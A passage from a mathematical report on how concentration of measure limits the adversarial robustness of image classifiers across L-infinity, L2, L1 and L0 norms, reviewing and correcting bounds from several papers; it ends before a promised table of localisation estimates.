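The bound is not loose, as the earlier example shows, even though this argument ignores the extra room in the corners of the L-infinity ball. The class in that example is the images whose first entry is below 0.5, so changing the other entries cannot move an image out of it. Only images within ε of the boundary can cross it, and they make up a fraction 2ε of the class, or 6.27% at ε = 8/255.

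The formula gives 1 − 2Φ(−2.507ε) for the same class. Near zero, Φ is almost a straight line with slope 0.399, so for small ε the formula gives about 2 × 0.399 × 2.507 × ε, or 2ε. The guarantee therefore matches the true share to first order for small budgets.

The table compares them at the usual budgets. Its last column is for the brightness class from the previous section, the images with an average below 0.5.

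| Budget | Guaranteed for every classifier | One-entry class | Mean-brightness class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 3.14% | 3.14% | practically 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 6.27% | 6.27% | practically 100% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 55% | 60% | practically 100% |

Of the three budgets, only MNIST's 0.3 gives a substantial guarantee, because it is a large part of the range from 0 to 1. The number of entries in an MNIST image does not affect the guarantee.

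For CIFAR-10, the L2 ball with the same volume as the L-infinity ball has radius 0.84. At that radius, the formula guarantees that 96.5% of the class in the running example is vulnerable, compared with 6.3% for the L-infinity ball. The L2 guarantee is higher because the L2 ball extends 0.84 along each axis, while the L-infinity ball extends only 0.031, and only the distance along the axis matters when the boundary is perpendicular to it.

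The simplified formula without Φ is too loose for these budgets. With the exponent corrected, it gives −9.1 at 8/255, −19 at 4/255, and 20% instead of 55% at 0.3. Shafahi and colleagues write that their simplified bound becomes vacuous for large n when the L-infinity budget is below 1. Since n does not appear in the formula, this is true only if U grows with n.

They also state that some sets have L-infinity expansions nearly matching their bound, so the weakness is inherent in the cube. The one-entry class confirms this at small budgets. At large budgets the match is looser, and a different class is harder to attack. This two-entry class contains the images whose first two entries are both below 0.707, which also fill half of the cube. At a budget of 0.5, the one-entry class is entirely vulnerable, but 8.6% of the two-entry class is still safe, and the attacker needs a budget of 0.55 to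 reach 95% of it. The smallest budget that is certain to reach 95% of any class that fills half of the cube is therefore between 0.55 and the 0.78 that the formula gives, both far above the budgets in use.

The guarantee from errors is weaker still. If the data fill the whole cube uniformly and the classifier has an error rate of 1%, the formula guarantees only that an L-infinity attack can reach an error from 1.11% of inputs at 4/255, 1.23% at 8/255 and 5.8% at 0.3, including the original 1%. The formula is again nearly tight, although the errors are now hardest to reach when they are in a corner of the cube. If the classifier is wrong exactly when the first four entries are all above 0.684, its error rate is 1%, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can reach an error from 1.46% of inputs.

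### The mean-brightness classifier

The average brightness of a random CIFAR-sized input has a standard deviation of 0.289/√3,072, or 0.0052. An attacker who brightens every entry by 8/255 raises the average by almost 0.031, about six standard deviations. That is enough to move all but a few in a billion of the images in the darker class across the boundary at 0.5.

For this class, the 95% radius in L-infinity shrinks like 1/√n, from 0.020 at MNIST's input size to 0.0015 at ImageNet's, as expected from the length of the L-infinity ball's diagonal. For the one-entry class, the radius is 0.475 at every input size.

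A formula from Prescott and colleagues covers both classifiers and everything in between. For a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the entries with a threshold, the L-infinity distance from an image to the boundary is the gap between the image's sum and the threshold, divided by the sum of the absolute weights. (In L2, the divisor is the Euclidean length of the weight vector.) An attacker with budget ε can therefore shift the weighted sum by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

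This shift has to be compared with the natural variation of the weighted sum. For random images in the cube, the standard deviation of the sum is 0.289 times the Euclidean length of the weight vector. The number of standard deviations that the attacker can cover is then

(ε/0.289) × (sum of absolute weights)/(Euclidean length of weights).

The last fraction is √m if m entries have equal weight and the rest have none, so it is 1 for a single entry and √n for all n. With L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255, a classifier that averages about 340 of the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-sized input is already vulnerable on 95% of a class that fills half of the cube.

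The L-infinity ball reaches √n times farther than the L2 ball, but how much of that extra reach an attacker can use depends on the classifier. The 6.3% figure holds for every classifier, but one that spreads its decision evenly over the entries can be vulnerable on nearly all of the class at the same budget.

The cube theorem uses only the volume of the regions and the density of the class. It contains no information about which entries identify a cat, so its bound has to allow for the one-entry classifier, even though that classifier is useless for recognising photographs. The bound can reasonably be criticised as too generous for this reason. A stronger L-infinity bound would need an assumption about how the evidence for the label is distributed among the entries.

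### Gaussian data

The same pattern appears when the data follow a Gaussian distribution. Prescott and colleagues prove that if a set has probability α, its ε-expansion has a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/‖Σ^(1/2)‖ₚ)

for every Lp norm with p of at least 2, including L-infinity. Σ is the covariance matrix of the data, and Σ^(1/2) is its square root, which turns a standard Gaussian vector into one with the covariance of the data. The double bars stand for the largest factor by which this matrix can stretch a vector, with lengths measured in the norm in question. In L-infinity that is the largest row sum of absolute values.

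The proof starts with a standard Gaussian, where the L-infinity expansion contains the L2 expansion, so the ordinary Gaussian inequality applies. For any other Gaussian, multiplying by the inverse of Σ^(1/2) turns the data into a standard Gaussian, and the stretching factor accounts for the change in distances.

If the entries are independent with the same standard deviation σ, the factor is σ, and the bound again does not depend on n. The sets that grow least in L-infinity are half-spaces with a boundary perpendicular to one of the axes, the Gaussian counterpart of the one-entry classifier. Only one coordinate has to change to cross such a boundary, so these half-spaces grow by the same amount in L2 and L-infinity. With σ = 1 and a budget of 1, the probability of such a half-space grows from 50% to 84%, or from 5% to 26%. In L2, every half-space with the same initial probability grows by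 the same amount, but in L-infinity a tilted one grows more.

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) uses this fact from the defender's side. If the classifier with the lowest error under L2 attack depends on only one entry of the input, it also has the lowest error under L-infinity attack with the same ε, and its error is the same under both attacks. This is because the L-infinity attacker is never weaker than the L2 attacker, and its extra freedom doesn't help against a classifier that uses only one entry.

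When the entries are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are, the Gaussian theorem can be much weaker. Suppose there are 3,072 entries with standard deviation σ and every pair has a correlation of 0.1. The largest row sum is then 17.6σ, so the guarantee at any budget equals the guarantee for uncorrelated data at a budget 17.6 times smaller. A half-space that depends on one entry still expands as if the divisor were σ. The exact limit lies between the theorem's bound and this half-space's expansion, and Prescott and colleagues note that it is generally hard to tell whether any set attains their bound. This is a reason to estimate the limit for images from data, which they do with half-spaces.

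### A thousand classes

So far the classifier has assigned half of the cube to the class. When there are many classes some of them must get much less, and the guarantee improves. Let f be the share of the cube that the classifier assigns to class c. The other labels cover 1 − f, so the expansion starts from there and the guarantee becomes

1 − U × Φ(−(Φ⁻¹(1 − f) + 2.507ε)).

Shafahi and colleagues suggest this version for L-infinity and mention ImageNet, where at least one of the 1,000 classes has an f of 0.001 or less. For f = 0.001, Φ⁻¹(1 − f) is 3.090. A budget of 4/255 adds 0.039 to this, which lowers the largest possible safe volume from 0.001 to 0.000875.

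If the class fills its region uniformly, U is 1,000, and the guarantee is 1 − 0.875, or about 12%. This is four times the 3.1% for a class that fills half of the cube, because a small region has more boundary relative to its volume. But the higher guarantee applies only to classes with small regions, and a classifier can assign nearly the whole cube to one class.

The 12% is also fragile, because it disappears once U exceeds about 1,140, which happens if the class leaves an eighth of its region empty. The class is then small enough to fit in the part of the region that the attacker may be unable to reach.

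The one-entry classifier is a bad choice for such a small region. The region would consist of images whose first entry is below 0.001, and the attacker could move all of them out with a change of 0.001. Using several entries works better. If the region consists of images whose first seven entries are all below 0.373, it still fills a thousandth of the cube, but a budget of 4/255 makes only 26% of it vulnerable. The lowest share that any classifier can achieve here is therefore between 12% and 26%, a wider gap than in the half-cube case.

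### Is the sphere more vulnerable than the cube?

Shafahi and colleagues remark that guarantees of L-infinity adversarial examples are much stronger on the sphere than on the cube. Their guarantee for the sphere also holds for L-infinity, because L-infinity distance never exceeds distance along the surface. For a CIFAR-sized input, the 95% radius on the unit sphere is therefore 0.046, the same as in L2, while the radius on the cube is 0.78.

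Most of this difference again comes from the scale. A typical entry of a point on this sphere is 0.018, so a budget of 0.046 lets the attacker change every entry by about 2.5 times the typical size. On a sphere of radius √n, the 95% radius is 2.54 for every n. Rescaling the sphere so that its entries vary as much as the cube's gives a 95% radius of 0.73, hardly better than 0.78.

At a budget of 8/255, the guaranteed share is still slightly larger on the sphere with matching entries than on the cube. For a half-sphere class it is about 8.7% by the normal approximation, compared with 6.3% on the cube. (The formula that Shafahi and colleagues use for the sphere is too loose at this budget to guarantee anything.) The share is larger because a single coordinate on the sphere follows a bell curve, which has more of its probability near the middle, where the boundary is, than a uniform distribution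 with the same spread. So their remark is correct for the sphere of radius 1, but on a common scale the sphere's advantage is a factor of about 1.4 at small budgets.

### Dohmatob's theorem

Elvis Dohmatob's *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (a 2019 conference paper, circulated in 2018 as a manuscript called *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*) makes the stronger claim that an L-infinity budget of order σ/√n is enough to fool any imperfect classifier on most inputs, where σ is the "natural noise level" of the class. If this were true, the L-infinity limits for large images would be severe.

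The main theorem assumes that the distribution μ of the class satisfies Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality with constant σ². This means that for every other distribution ν that has a density relative to μ,

W₂(ν, μ) ≤ √(2σ² × KL(ν‖μ)).

W₂ is the minimum root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. KL is the relative entropy, which measures how much ν differs from μ without regard to distance. A Gaussian satisfies the inequality if its variance is at most σ² in every direction. The uniform distribution on the pixel cube also satisfies it, with σ = 0.399, because the map from the standard Gaussian to the cube shrinks distances by a factor of at least 2.507. The classifier can be of any kind, as long as it mislabels a nonzero share of the class, called err.

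Concentration follows in a few lines. Let ν₁ be the class restricted to the inputs that the classifier mislabels, and ν₂ the class restricted to the inputs that are safe at budget ε. The relative entropy of ν₁ is ln(1/err), and that of ν₂ is ln(1/safe share). Every safe input is more than ε away from every mislabelled one, so turning ν₁ into ν₂ means moving all the probability by at least ε. Going from ν₁ to μ and then from μ to ν₂ cannot be shorter than the direct route, which gives

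ε ≤ σ√(2 ln(1/err)) + σ√(2 ln(1/safe share)).

We write ε₀ for the first term on the right. When ε exceeds ε₀, the share of the class on which the classifier stays correct under attack is at most exp(−(ε − ε₀)²/(2σ²)). This bound holds in L2. It is less precise than the Gaussian inequality but applies to many more distributions.

The L-infinity claim is a corollary for flat space that replaces ε₀ with ε₀/√n and σ with σ/√n. The one-entry classifier is a counterexample. Suppose the class fills the pixel cube uniformly, with n = 3,072, and the classifier mislabels an image exactly when its first entry is above 0.99. The error rate is 1%, and ε₀ is 0.399 × √(2 ln 100), or 1.21. Dividing ε₀ by √n gives 0.022. According to the corollary, the accuracy under attack at 8/255 should be at most 42%. But the attacker can reach an error only if the first entry is above 0.959, so the accuracy is 95.9%.

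This does not depend on the edges of the cube. For a Gaussian class with standard deviation σ in 3,072 dimensions, a classifier that errs when the first entry is more than 2.33σ above its mean has an accuracy of 98.7% at a budget of 0.11σ, whereas the corollary allows at most 1%.

The mistake is in the step from L2 to L-infinity. The manuscript's proof starts from the fact that the L2 size of a change is at most √n times its L-infinity size, so the L-infinity ball of radius ε fits inside the L2 ball of radius √n × ε. The proof then assumes the reverse, that this L2 ball fits inside the L-infinity ball. The largest L2 ball that does fit has radius ε, which removes the factor √n. The corollary has the same problem for every Lp norm with p above 2, but the inclusion it needs is true for norms between L1 and L2.

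With this correction, the theorem gives the same threshold in L-infinity as in L2. For the uniform cube and an error rate of 1%, this threshold is 1.21, which is more than any entry can change. The corrected corollary therefore implies nothing about L-infinity attacks in this case. The Gaussian inequality is more useful here because it gives a guarantee of 1.23% at 8/255.

Dohmatob also reports experiments that seem to support the corollary. As the L-infinity budget increases, a convolutional network with 98% accuracy on MNIST loses accuracy slowly at first, then rapidly beyond a certain point, until it does no better than chance. A network trained on simulated data behaves similarly. But each experiment tests one trained network, which may combine many entries much as the mean-brightness classifier does, so the experiments do not test whether every classifier has to behave like this.

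There is a good reason for it in the simulated data, which are a variant of a toy problem that Dohmatob takes from Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues. In the original problem, the label is +1 or −1. The first entry equals the label 70% of the time and its negative otherwise. Each other entry is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is of order 1/√n. None of these entries is informative alone, but with 3,072 entries and η = 0.055, the sign of their average matches the label at least 99% of the time.

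An attacker who can change every entry by 2η, or 0.11, can move the mean of each weak entry from one label's value to the other's. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with accuracy of at least 1 − δ then has accuracy of at most 7δ/3 under this attack, which is 2.3% if the original accuracy is 99%. A classifier that uses only the first entry withstands any budget below 1 but is only 70% accurate.

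Here an L-infinity limit of order 1/√n holds for every accurate classifier. It depends on the two classes being close together in L-infinity and on the evidence being spread thinly over thousands of entries, neither of which follows from concentration of measure. In *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, Dohmatob (2020) later derived limits directly from the geometry of the class distributions. Dohmatob treated the attack as an optimal transport problem, pairing inputs of one class with inputs of the other that an attacker could make indistinguishable from them. The resulting bounds do not require the classifier to make any errors before the attack.

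## Working out the L0 bound, and the three norms compared

An L0 budget limits how many entries an attacker changes, but each of those entries can go from black to white. The L0 radius grows like √n. For the running case at CIFAR-10's input size, the standard formula guarantees that an attacker who can change 116 of the 3,072 entries reaches 95% of the class. If an image has four times as many entries, the attacker needs only twice as many changes, so the share of entries they have to change halves.

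### Why the L2 argument fails

The cube inequality comes from a map that shrinks Euclidean distances, so any other norm needs a comparison with L2. For L1, where the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to the entries, this works. The L1 size of a change is at most √n times its L2 size, so an L1 attacker with budget ε can make every change with an L2 size of up to ε/√n. The guarantee is therefore

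1 − U × Φ(−2.507ε/√n),

and the 95% radius for the running case is 0.78√n, which is 22 for MNIST, 43 for CIFAR-10 and 303 for ImageNet. (The simplified L1 formula that Shafahi and colleagues print has the same misprint as their L2 formula, with 2π in the exponent where the proof leads to π.)

No such comparison is possible for L0. Brightening every entry of a CIFAR-sized image by one millionth has an L2 size of only 0.00006 but an L0 size of 3,072, the largest possible. Every L2 ball, however small, therefore contains changes that an L0 attacker limited to fewer entries cannot make. In the general formula, the budget for a norm with p below 2 is multiplied by n^(1/2 − 1/p). At CIFAR-10's input size, this factor is 1/55 for p = 1 and about 1/170,000 for p = ½. It approaches zero as p does, so in the limit the formula treats any attack budget as zero.

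### Counting changes

The replacement uses McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to functions of n independent entries whose value changes by at most 1 when a single entry changes. One such function is the number of entries brighter than 0.5. The probability that the function exceeds its average by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/n), and the same bound holds for falling below the average by t or more. With 3,072 entries, the count of bright entries is at least 100 above its average in at most 0.15% of random images.

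Suppose a classifier assigns at most half of the cube to class c, and let A be the region it assigns to other classes. For any image x, let f(x) be the smallest number of entries an attacker must change to move x into A. Changing one entry of x changes f(x) by at most 1, so McDiarmid's inequality applies to f.

The average of f, which we call m, cannot be large. Every image in A has f = 0, and A covers at least half of the cube, so at least half of all images fall short of the average by m. The inequality allows this only if exp(−2m²/n) is at least ½, which means that m is at most √(n ln 2/2), or 0.59√n. Going upwards from the average, the share of images that need k or more changes is at most

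exp(−2(k − 0.59√n)²/n)

for any k above 0.59√n. A little algebra shows that this is never more than 2exp(−k²/n), which is easier to use. The safe images are among those that need more than k changes, so the guarantee for class c is

1 − 2U × exp(−k²/n).

Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, gave another proof of the simpler limit, by induction on the number of entries. There are two ways to move a point into A. One is to keep its last entry and consider only the points of A that share it. The other is to change the last entry, which adds one to the L0 distance, and consider all the points of A. Comparing the two options extends the limit from n entries to n + 1. Talagrand also derived the sharper limit and noted that it equals the best one known from McDiarmid's approach. Shafahi and colleagues follow Talagrand's proof for their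 theorem on sparse attacks.

Both proofs need the entries to be independent, but each entry can have any distribution. Mahloujifar and colleagues derive the guarantee from errors by applying the same result with the error region in place of A. If the error rate is α, an attacker who changes k entries can cause an error on at least a fraction 1 − exp(−k²/n)/α of inputs. An error rate of 1% gives a 95% radius of 2.76√n, which is 77 entries for MNIST, 153 for CIFAR-10 and 1,070 for ImageNet. These figures apply to images with independent entries, not to photographs, where neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

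### The running case and the sparse budgets

With U = 2, the guarantee is 1 − 4exp(−k²/n). It is positive once k exceeds 1.18√n and reaches 95% at k = 2.09√n.

| Input size | Guarantee starts at | 95% radius | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 784 | 33 | 59 | 7.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 3,072 | 66 | 116 | 3.8% |
| ImageNet, 150,528 | 457 | 812 | 0.54% |

Most sparse budgets in use are smaller than the 95% radius, but some published examples are far larger. Shafahi and colleagues show a sparse attack that makes a standard ImageNet network classify an image of an Egyptian cat as a traffic light. The attack has an L0 size of 5,000, about six times that radius.

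To find out how much of the shortfall is due to the formula, we need a class that is hard to attack with sparse changes. A good candidate is the majority class, which contains all images with fewer than half of their entries brighter than 0.5. To move an image out of this class, the attacker has to brighten enough dark entries to bring the number of bright ones up to half. The count of bright entries has a standard deviation of √n/2, so the 95% radius is about 0.98√n, or 27, 54 and 380 entries for the three input sizes.

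The table compares the formula with the majority class at several of the budgets. For budgets measured in pixels, the formula treats each pixel as one unit, and the majority class is defined by the number of pixels with a red value above 0.5.

| Budget | Guaranteed by the formula | Vulnerable in the majority class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 24 entries | none | 92% |
| MNIST, 50 entries | 84% | practically 100% |
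| CIFAR-10, 24 entries | none | 62% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 entries | none | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 entries | 85% | practically 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels (up to 60 entries) | none | 79% |
| ImageNet, 150 entries | none | 56% |
| ImageNet, 100 pixels (up to 300 entries) | none | 63% |
| ImageNet-100, 200 pixels (up to 600 entries) | none | 93% |

In the last row, putting 600 entries into the formula would give a guarantee of 63%, but the formula gives no guarantee for an attacker limited to 200 pixels. The formula's 95% radius is 67 of 1,024 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 469 of 50,176 pixels for ImageNet.

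The formula guarantees nothing at some budgets where the majority class is quite vulnerable. This is because the formula is loose, not because some other class is much harder to attack.

### Dai and Gifford's theorem

In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) prove bounds for every Lp norm on images with a finite bit depth, where each entry takes one of 2ᵇ evenly spaced values. Ordinary image files have b = 8. They use n for the side length of a square image, so their radius "of order n" is of order √n in this report's notation.

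The theorem applies to the region of images that a classifier gives a certain label, if that region is not empty and contains at most half of all images. For every c above 0, less than 2exp(−2c²) of the region is robust to all changes to c√n + 2 entries. Setting this fraction to 5% gives c = 1.36 and a 95% radius of 40 entries for MNIST, 77 for CIFAR-10 and 529 for ImageNet. These figures also hold for the running case and are about a third lower than those from the simpler formula.

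The improvement is greater for small regions. Suppose a classifier assigns a thousandth of the cube to a class, and the class fills this region evenly. At CIFAR-10's input size, Talagrand's simpler limit gives a 95% radius of 174 entries, while Dai and Gifford's remains 77.

The proof treats the set of all images as a network called a Hamming graph, where each image is a node and a link joins two images that differ in exactly one entry. The L0 distance between two images is then the fewest steps between them. For black-and-white images of 3 by 3 pixels, the graph has 512 nodes with nine links each, and 130 nodes lie within three steps of any node, including itself.

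If an image in a region is safe against k changes, everything within k steps of it also lies in the region. A theorem that L. H. Harper published in 1999 gives a minimum for how much a set of nodes grows with each step. If too many images were safe, the set of everything within k steps of them would be larger than the region that must contain it.

Harper's minimum is a binomial probability, the same kind of probability that describes how many entries of a random image are bright. Dai and Gifford replace it with a simpler exponential, which costs some precision. If we keep the binomial and approximate it by a normal curve, the guarantee for large n becomes

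1 − U × Φ(−2k/√n).

This has the same form as the L2 guarantee. It gives a 95% radius of 0.98√n for the running case, which the majority class attains. The right-hand column of the table above therefore also gives, to within about a percentage point, the minimum share of the class that is vulnerable under any classifier in the running case. At 24 entries on CIFAR-10, that share is at least about 62%. Talagrand had suspected that evenly balanced black-and-white entries are the worst case for the attacker, and the majority class in effect reduces every entry to black or white.

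These L0 bounds do not depend on the bit depth. They also hold for the continuous cube, because if we pick a large number of brightness levels at random for each entry, the images that use only these levels form a Hamming graph and sample the cube evenly.

### Why the order cannot improve

Dai and Gifford also show that no bound that holds for all classifiers can have a radius of lower order than √n in L0 or L1. Their example is the mean-brightness classifier. To change class, an image in the darker class must gain enough total brightness to reach the midpoint, and a typical image is short of it by an amount of order √n. They prove that at least a fraction 1 − 4c of the class keeps its label under every change of L0 or L1 size c√n − 2.

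For CIFAR-10, this puts the 95% radius of the class at 11 or more in both norms, against the upper limit of 77 for every classifier. A direct calculation is more informative. The 95% radius of the mean-brightness class in L1 is 0.57√n, or 31 for CIFAR-10. In L0 it is 32 entries, because the best sparse attack turns the darkest entries white and gains almost a full unit of brightness from each. (In L-infinity, the same class is extremely easy to attack, as the previous section showed.)

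The majority class has an L0 radius of 54, so it resists sparse attacks better than the mean-brightness class. Turning one black entry white changes the total brightness by 1, which is about 3.5 times the standard deviation of an entry's brightness (0.289). In the majority class, the same change moves the count of bright entries by 1, which is only twice the standard deviation of an entry that is either bright or dark (0.5). A defender against sparse attacks does better by limiting how much any single entry can contribute.

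An attack that needed only log n changes would have to exploit a weakness specific to the classifier. Trained networks may well have such weaknesses, but concentration of measure does not imply that they do.

### How bit depth changes the L2 radius

Dai and Gifford first obtain their L2 bound from the L0 bound. No entry can change by more than 1, so a change to k entries has an L2 size of at most √k. The resulting L2 radius grows like the fourth root of n. At CIFAR-10's input size, 77 entries give a radius of 8.8. For black-and-white images this growth rate is correct, since every changed entry changes by exactly 1. The majority class then has an L2 radius of √54, or 7.3.

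With more brightness levels, the attacker can spread a change thinly over many entries, which is much cheaper in L2. Dai and Gifford therefore prove a further bound in three moves. They shift the image at random within the small cell of the continuous cube that surrounds it, apply the cube inequality there, and round the result to the nearest available image. The shift and the rounding cost at most √n/2ᵇ each, so the 95% radius is at most

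2.72 + 2√n/2ᵇ.

At eight bits, this is 3.15 for a CIFAR-sized image. The constant of 2.72 is larger than necessary because the proof drops the factor 2.507 from the cube inequality and replaces Φ with a simpler expression. Keeping the factor and Φ reduces the constant to 0.78 and the total to 1.21. The published lower limit for the same case, from the mean-brightness classifier, is 0.013, so the published L2 bounds differ by a factor of about 240.

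For an ImageNet-sized image at eight bits, the rounding term alone is 3.0, partly because the proof allows for the worst possible rounding in every entry. But rounding also increases the L2 size of the change an attacker needs. To reach 95% of the mean-brightness class, an attacker has to raise the average by about 0.37 of a brightness level. In the continuous cube, the attacker can raise every entry by that amount, for an L2 size of 0.57. With eight bits, the attacker has to raise 37% of the entries by one full level, for an L2 size of 0.93. At CIFAR-10's input size, the necessary change is 2.6 levels per entry, and rounding makes almost no difference.

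A higher bit depth therefore makes images easier to attack in L2. *Fundamental limits on the robustness of image classifiers*, a later conference paper by the same pair, also reports this result. The extra levels are too fine for a person to notice, but they give the attacker more small changes to choose from.

### People as classifiers

Bounds that hold for every classifier also hold for people. Dai and Gifford imagine a person in a room who looks at images on a monitor and gives each one a label or none. A memory stores the answers so that the same image always gets the same answer, which makes the whole arrangement a classifier in the sense of the theorem. If no label fits random static, at least half of all possible images have no label, and the theorem applies to the labelled images taken together. Most of them can therefore lose their label through a change to about 1.36√n entries.

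Line drawings make this less surprising. A line one pixel wide across a 224 by 224 image covers 224 of its 50,176 pixels. Doubling the side of the image doubles the length of the line but quadruples the number of pixels, so the number of pixels in a line drawing grows like the square root of the image's pixel count, as the L0 radius does. For a 224 by 224 image, Dai and Gifford's 95% radius is 306 pixels, enough for a line about 1.4 times as long as the image is wide. They illustrate this by laying a sparse outline of a parachute over a photograph and over random static. The parachute is easy to see in both.

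This complicates the word "adversarial". It normally suggests that the classifier made a mistake that a person would not make. The volume-based guarantee counts any change of label, and drawing a parachute on an image may well justify a new one. At a budget where the bound binds for every classifier, it binds for the person in the room too, so the permitted changes include some that alter what people see. A machine that agreed with people about every image would be just as "vulnerable". The guarantee then establishes that most images in the region lie close to its boundary, and whether crossing the boundary is an error is a separate matter. (The guarantee from errors avoids this problem if human judgment defines the true label.)

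Dai and Gifford conclude that a vision system should respond to the small changes that matter to people and be robust to the rest, and they suggest training systems on the changes that matter. This seems right but incomplete, because nobody has a good description of which changes those are. L0 size does not identify them. In a picture of an ox from Shafahi and colleagues, an L-infinity attack visibly distorts the smooth sky, while the changes from a sparse attack are hidden in the grass.

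Line drawings also fail to explain the L2 bound. Turning a 45-pixel line from black to white in a CIFAR-sized image changes 135 entries and has an L2 size of 11.6, about 15 times the 95% radius of the running case. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that line drawings can be large in L2. They mention that people are unusually sensitive to certain small cues, such as those that make a piece of toast look like a face, but leave the L2 case open.

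A more basic reservation about applying the argument to photographs is that the theorem counts every labelled image equally, and photographs are a negligible fraction of these. By the theorem's own conclusion, most labelled images can be made meaningless with a few strokes. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) starts by observing that people can still recognise any ImageNet picture after a few of its pixels are changed. The paper uses Talagrand's inequality in the opposite direction, to derive how localised the data must be for a classifier to be robust in L0, as the next section discusses.

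### The norms side by side

A radius is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the space, so Dai and Gifford compare it with the average distance between two random images. In L0 this distance is n, because two random images in the continuous cube differ in every entry. The average absolute difference per entry is 1/3, so the L1 distance is n/3. The average squared difference is 1/6, so the L2 distance is about √(n/6). The L-infinity distance is the largest of the n differences, which is almost 1.

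As the input dimension grows, the distance to another class becomes vanishingly small compared with the distance between random images in every finite p-norm. The ratio falls more slowly for larger p, and in L-infinity it does not fall. The L-infinity radius for the running case stays between 0.55 and 0.78 while the distance between random images approaches 1. Dai and Gifford state the result for any p-norm, but it holds only for finite p.

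All the radii in the table are for 95% of the running case. The L0 and L-infinity radii barely depend on bit depth unless there are very few brightness levels. For L2, bit depth matters when images are large. With a fixed number of levels, the L2 radius eventually grows like n^(1/4), so the ratio then falls like 1/n^(1/4) rather than 1/√n.

| Norm | Radius in the continuous cube | Distance between random images | Ratio as n grows | Ratio for CIFAR-10 | Radius at finite bit depth |
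|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | about 0.98√n (2.09√n by the simpler formula) | n | 0.98/√n, falls to 0 | 1.8% (3.8%) | the same |
| L1 | at most 0.78√n | n/3 | at most 2.3/√n, falls to 0 | at most 4.2% | same order, up to 0.98√n for black-and-white images |
| L2 | at most 0.78 | √(n/6) | at most 1.9/√n, falls to 0 | at most 3.5% | at most 0.78 + 2√n/2ᵇ, and of order n^(1/4) for large n |
| L-infinity | between 0.55 and 0.78 | almost 1 | stays between 0.55 and 0.78 | 56% to 79% | at most 2/2ᵇ higher, but 1 for black-and-white images |

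## Allowing for images that fill only a tiny part of the pixel space

In all three norms the guarantee is 1 − U × s, so it is positive only if U is below 1/s. U is 2 in the running example but far larger for real image classes, because photographs take up very little of the pixel cube.

### The largest U that each budget allows

For L2 and L-infinity, s is Φ(−2.507ε). For L0, the sharpest formula from the previous section gives Φ(−2k/√n). The table lists 1/s for some budgets in use. For a class in which every entry varies uniformly and independently over the same interval of the brightness scale, the last column gives the share of the scale that the interval must cover for the bound to take effect.

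| Norm | Budget | Largest U | Part of the scale covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | MNIST, 0.3 | 4.4 | 0.998 |
| L-infinity | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2.13 | 0.9998 |
| L-infinity | ImageNet, 4/255 | 2.06 | 0.999995 |
| L2 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.9993 |
| L2 | ImageNet, 3.0 | 3.6 × 10¹³ | 0.9998 |
| L0 | MNIST, 100 entries | of order 10¹² | 0.96 |
| L0 | CIFAR-10, 24 entries | 5.2 | 0.9995 |
| L0 | CIFAR-10, 100 entries | about 6,500 | 0.997 |
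| L0 | ImageNet, 100 pixels | 5.4 | 0.99999 |

At the L2 budget for CIFAR-10, the bound is vacuous for any class that fills less than about a tenth of the cube. The limit for ImageNet is a far smaller fraction, but in 150,528 dimensions the class must still have at least the volume of a cube of side 0.9998. In L-infinity, the bound is vacuous at every budget once U exceeds 164, because the formula allows 0.6% of the cube to be safe even at ε = 1, when the attacker can replace the whole image.

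Because U is a maximum, a small clump of near-identical images can make it very large even if the rest of the class is spread out. A simple fix is to apply the theorem only to the rest of the class, so that the guarantee no longer covers the clump. This doesn't work if nearly the whole class occupies a tiny volume.

Shafahi and colleagues interpret U informally as an inverse measure of image complexity. U is lowest, at 1, when all pixels vary evenly and independently, and high when neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

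### Localised classes

When the dimension is high, even a weak correlation between entries can confine images to a tiny share of the cube. The 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-sized image can be divided into 1,536 neighbouring pairs. If the two entries of a pair never differ by more than half the brightness scale, a quarter of the possibilities for each pair are excluded, and the share of the cube that remains is 0.75 to the power of 1,536, or about 10⁻¹⁹².

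Such volumes are usually written as exp(−λn), where λ measures how localised the class is and equals 0.14 in the example. A class that lies in a region of this volume has an average density of exp(λn) there, so U is at least that large.

In L2, the uncovered volume s is roughly exp(−πε²) when ε is large. The product U × s is then at least about exp(λn − πε²), and the guarantee can be positive only if

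ε > √(λn/π).

In L0, the simple formula has s = 2exp(−k²/n), and the same comparison gives

k > n√λ.

The sharper limit from McDiarmid's inequality lowers this count to about n√(λ/2). The simple formula gives no guarantee when λ is 1 or more, even if the attacker can change every pixel. The same is true of the sharper formula once λ reaches about 2.

These thresholds remove the advantage that high dimension seemed to give the attacker. With a fixed U, the L2 radius stays constant while the cube's diagonal grows like √n. With a fixed λ, the radius also grows like √n, so it remains a constant fraction, √(λ/π), of the diagonal. If λ rises with n, the bound is weaker for larger images.

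### Estimating λ for photographs

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated λ for three image collections, each at four sizes from 32 to 96 pixels a side. VegSeed contains photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 of 30 dishes. ResynthDB contains images from ten AI generators, and the task is to identify which one made each image.

For each class, they found the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then found the smallest box with sides along these directions that contains every image in the class. The box's volume is the product of its side lengths, and λ is minus the logarithm of that volume, divided by n.

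A box in n dimensions has no volume unless there are more than n images, and a VegSeed class has only 300. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. The table gives the average λ across classes and the L2 radius at which the bound starts to limit robustness for VegSeed.

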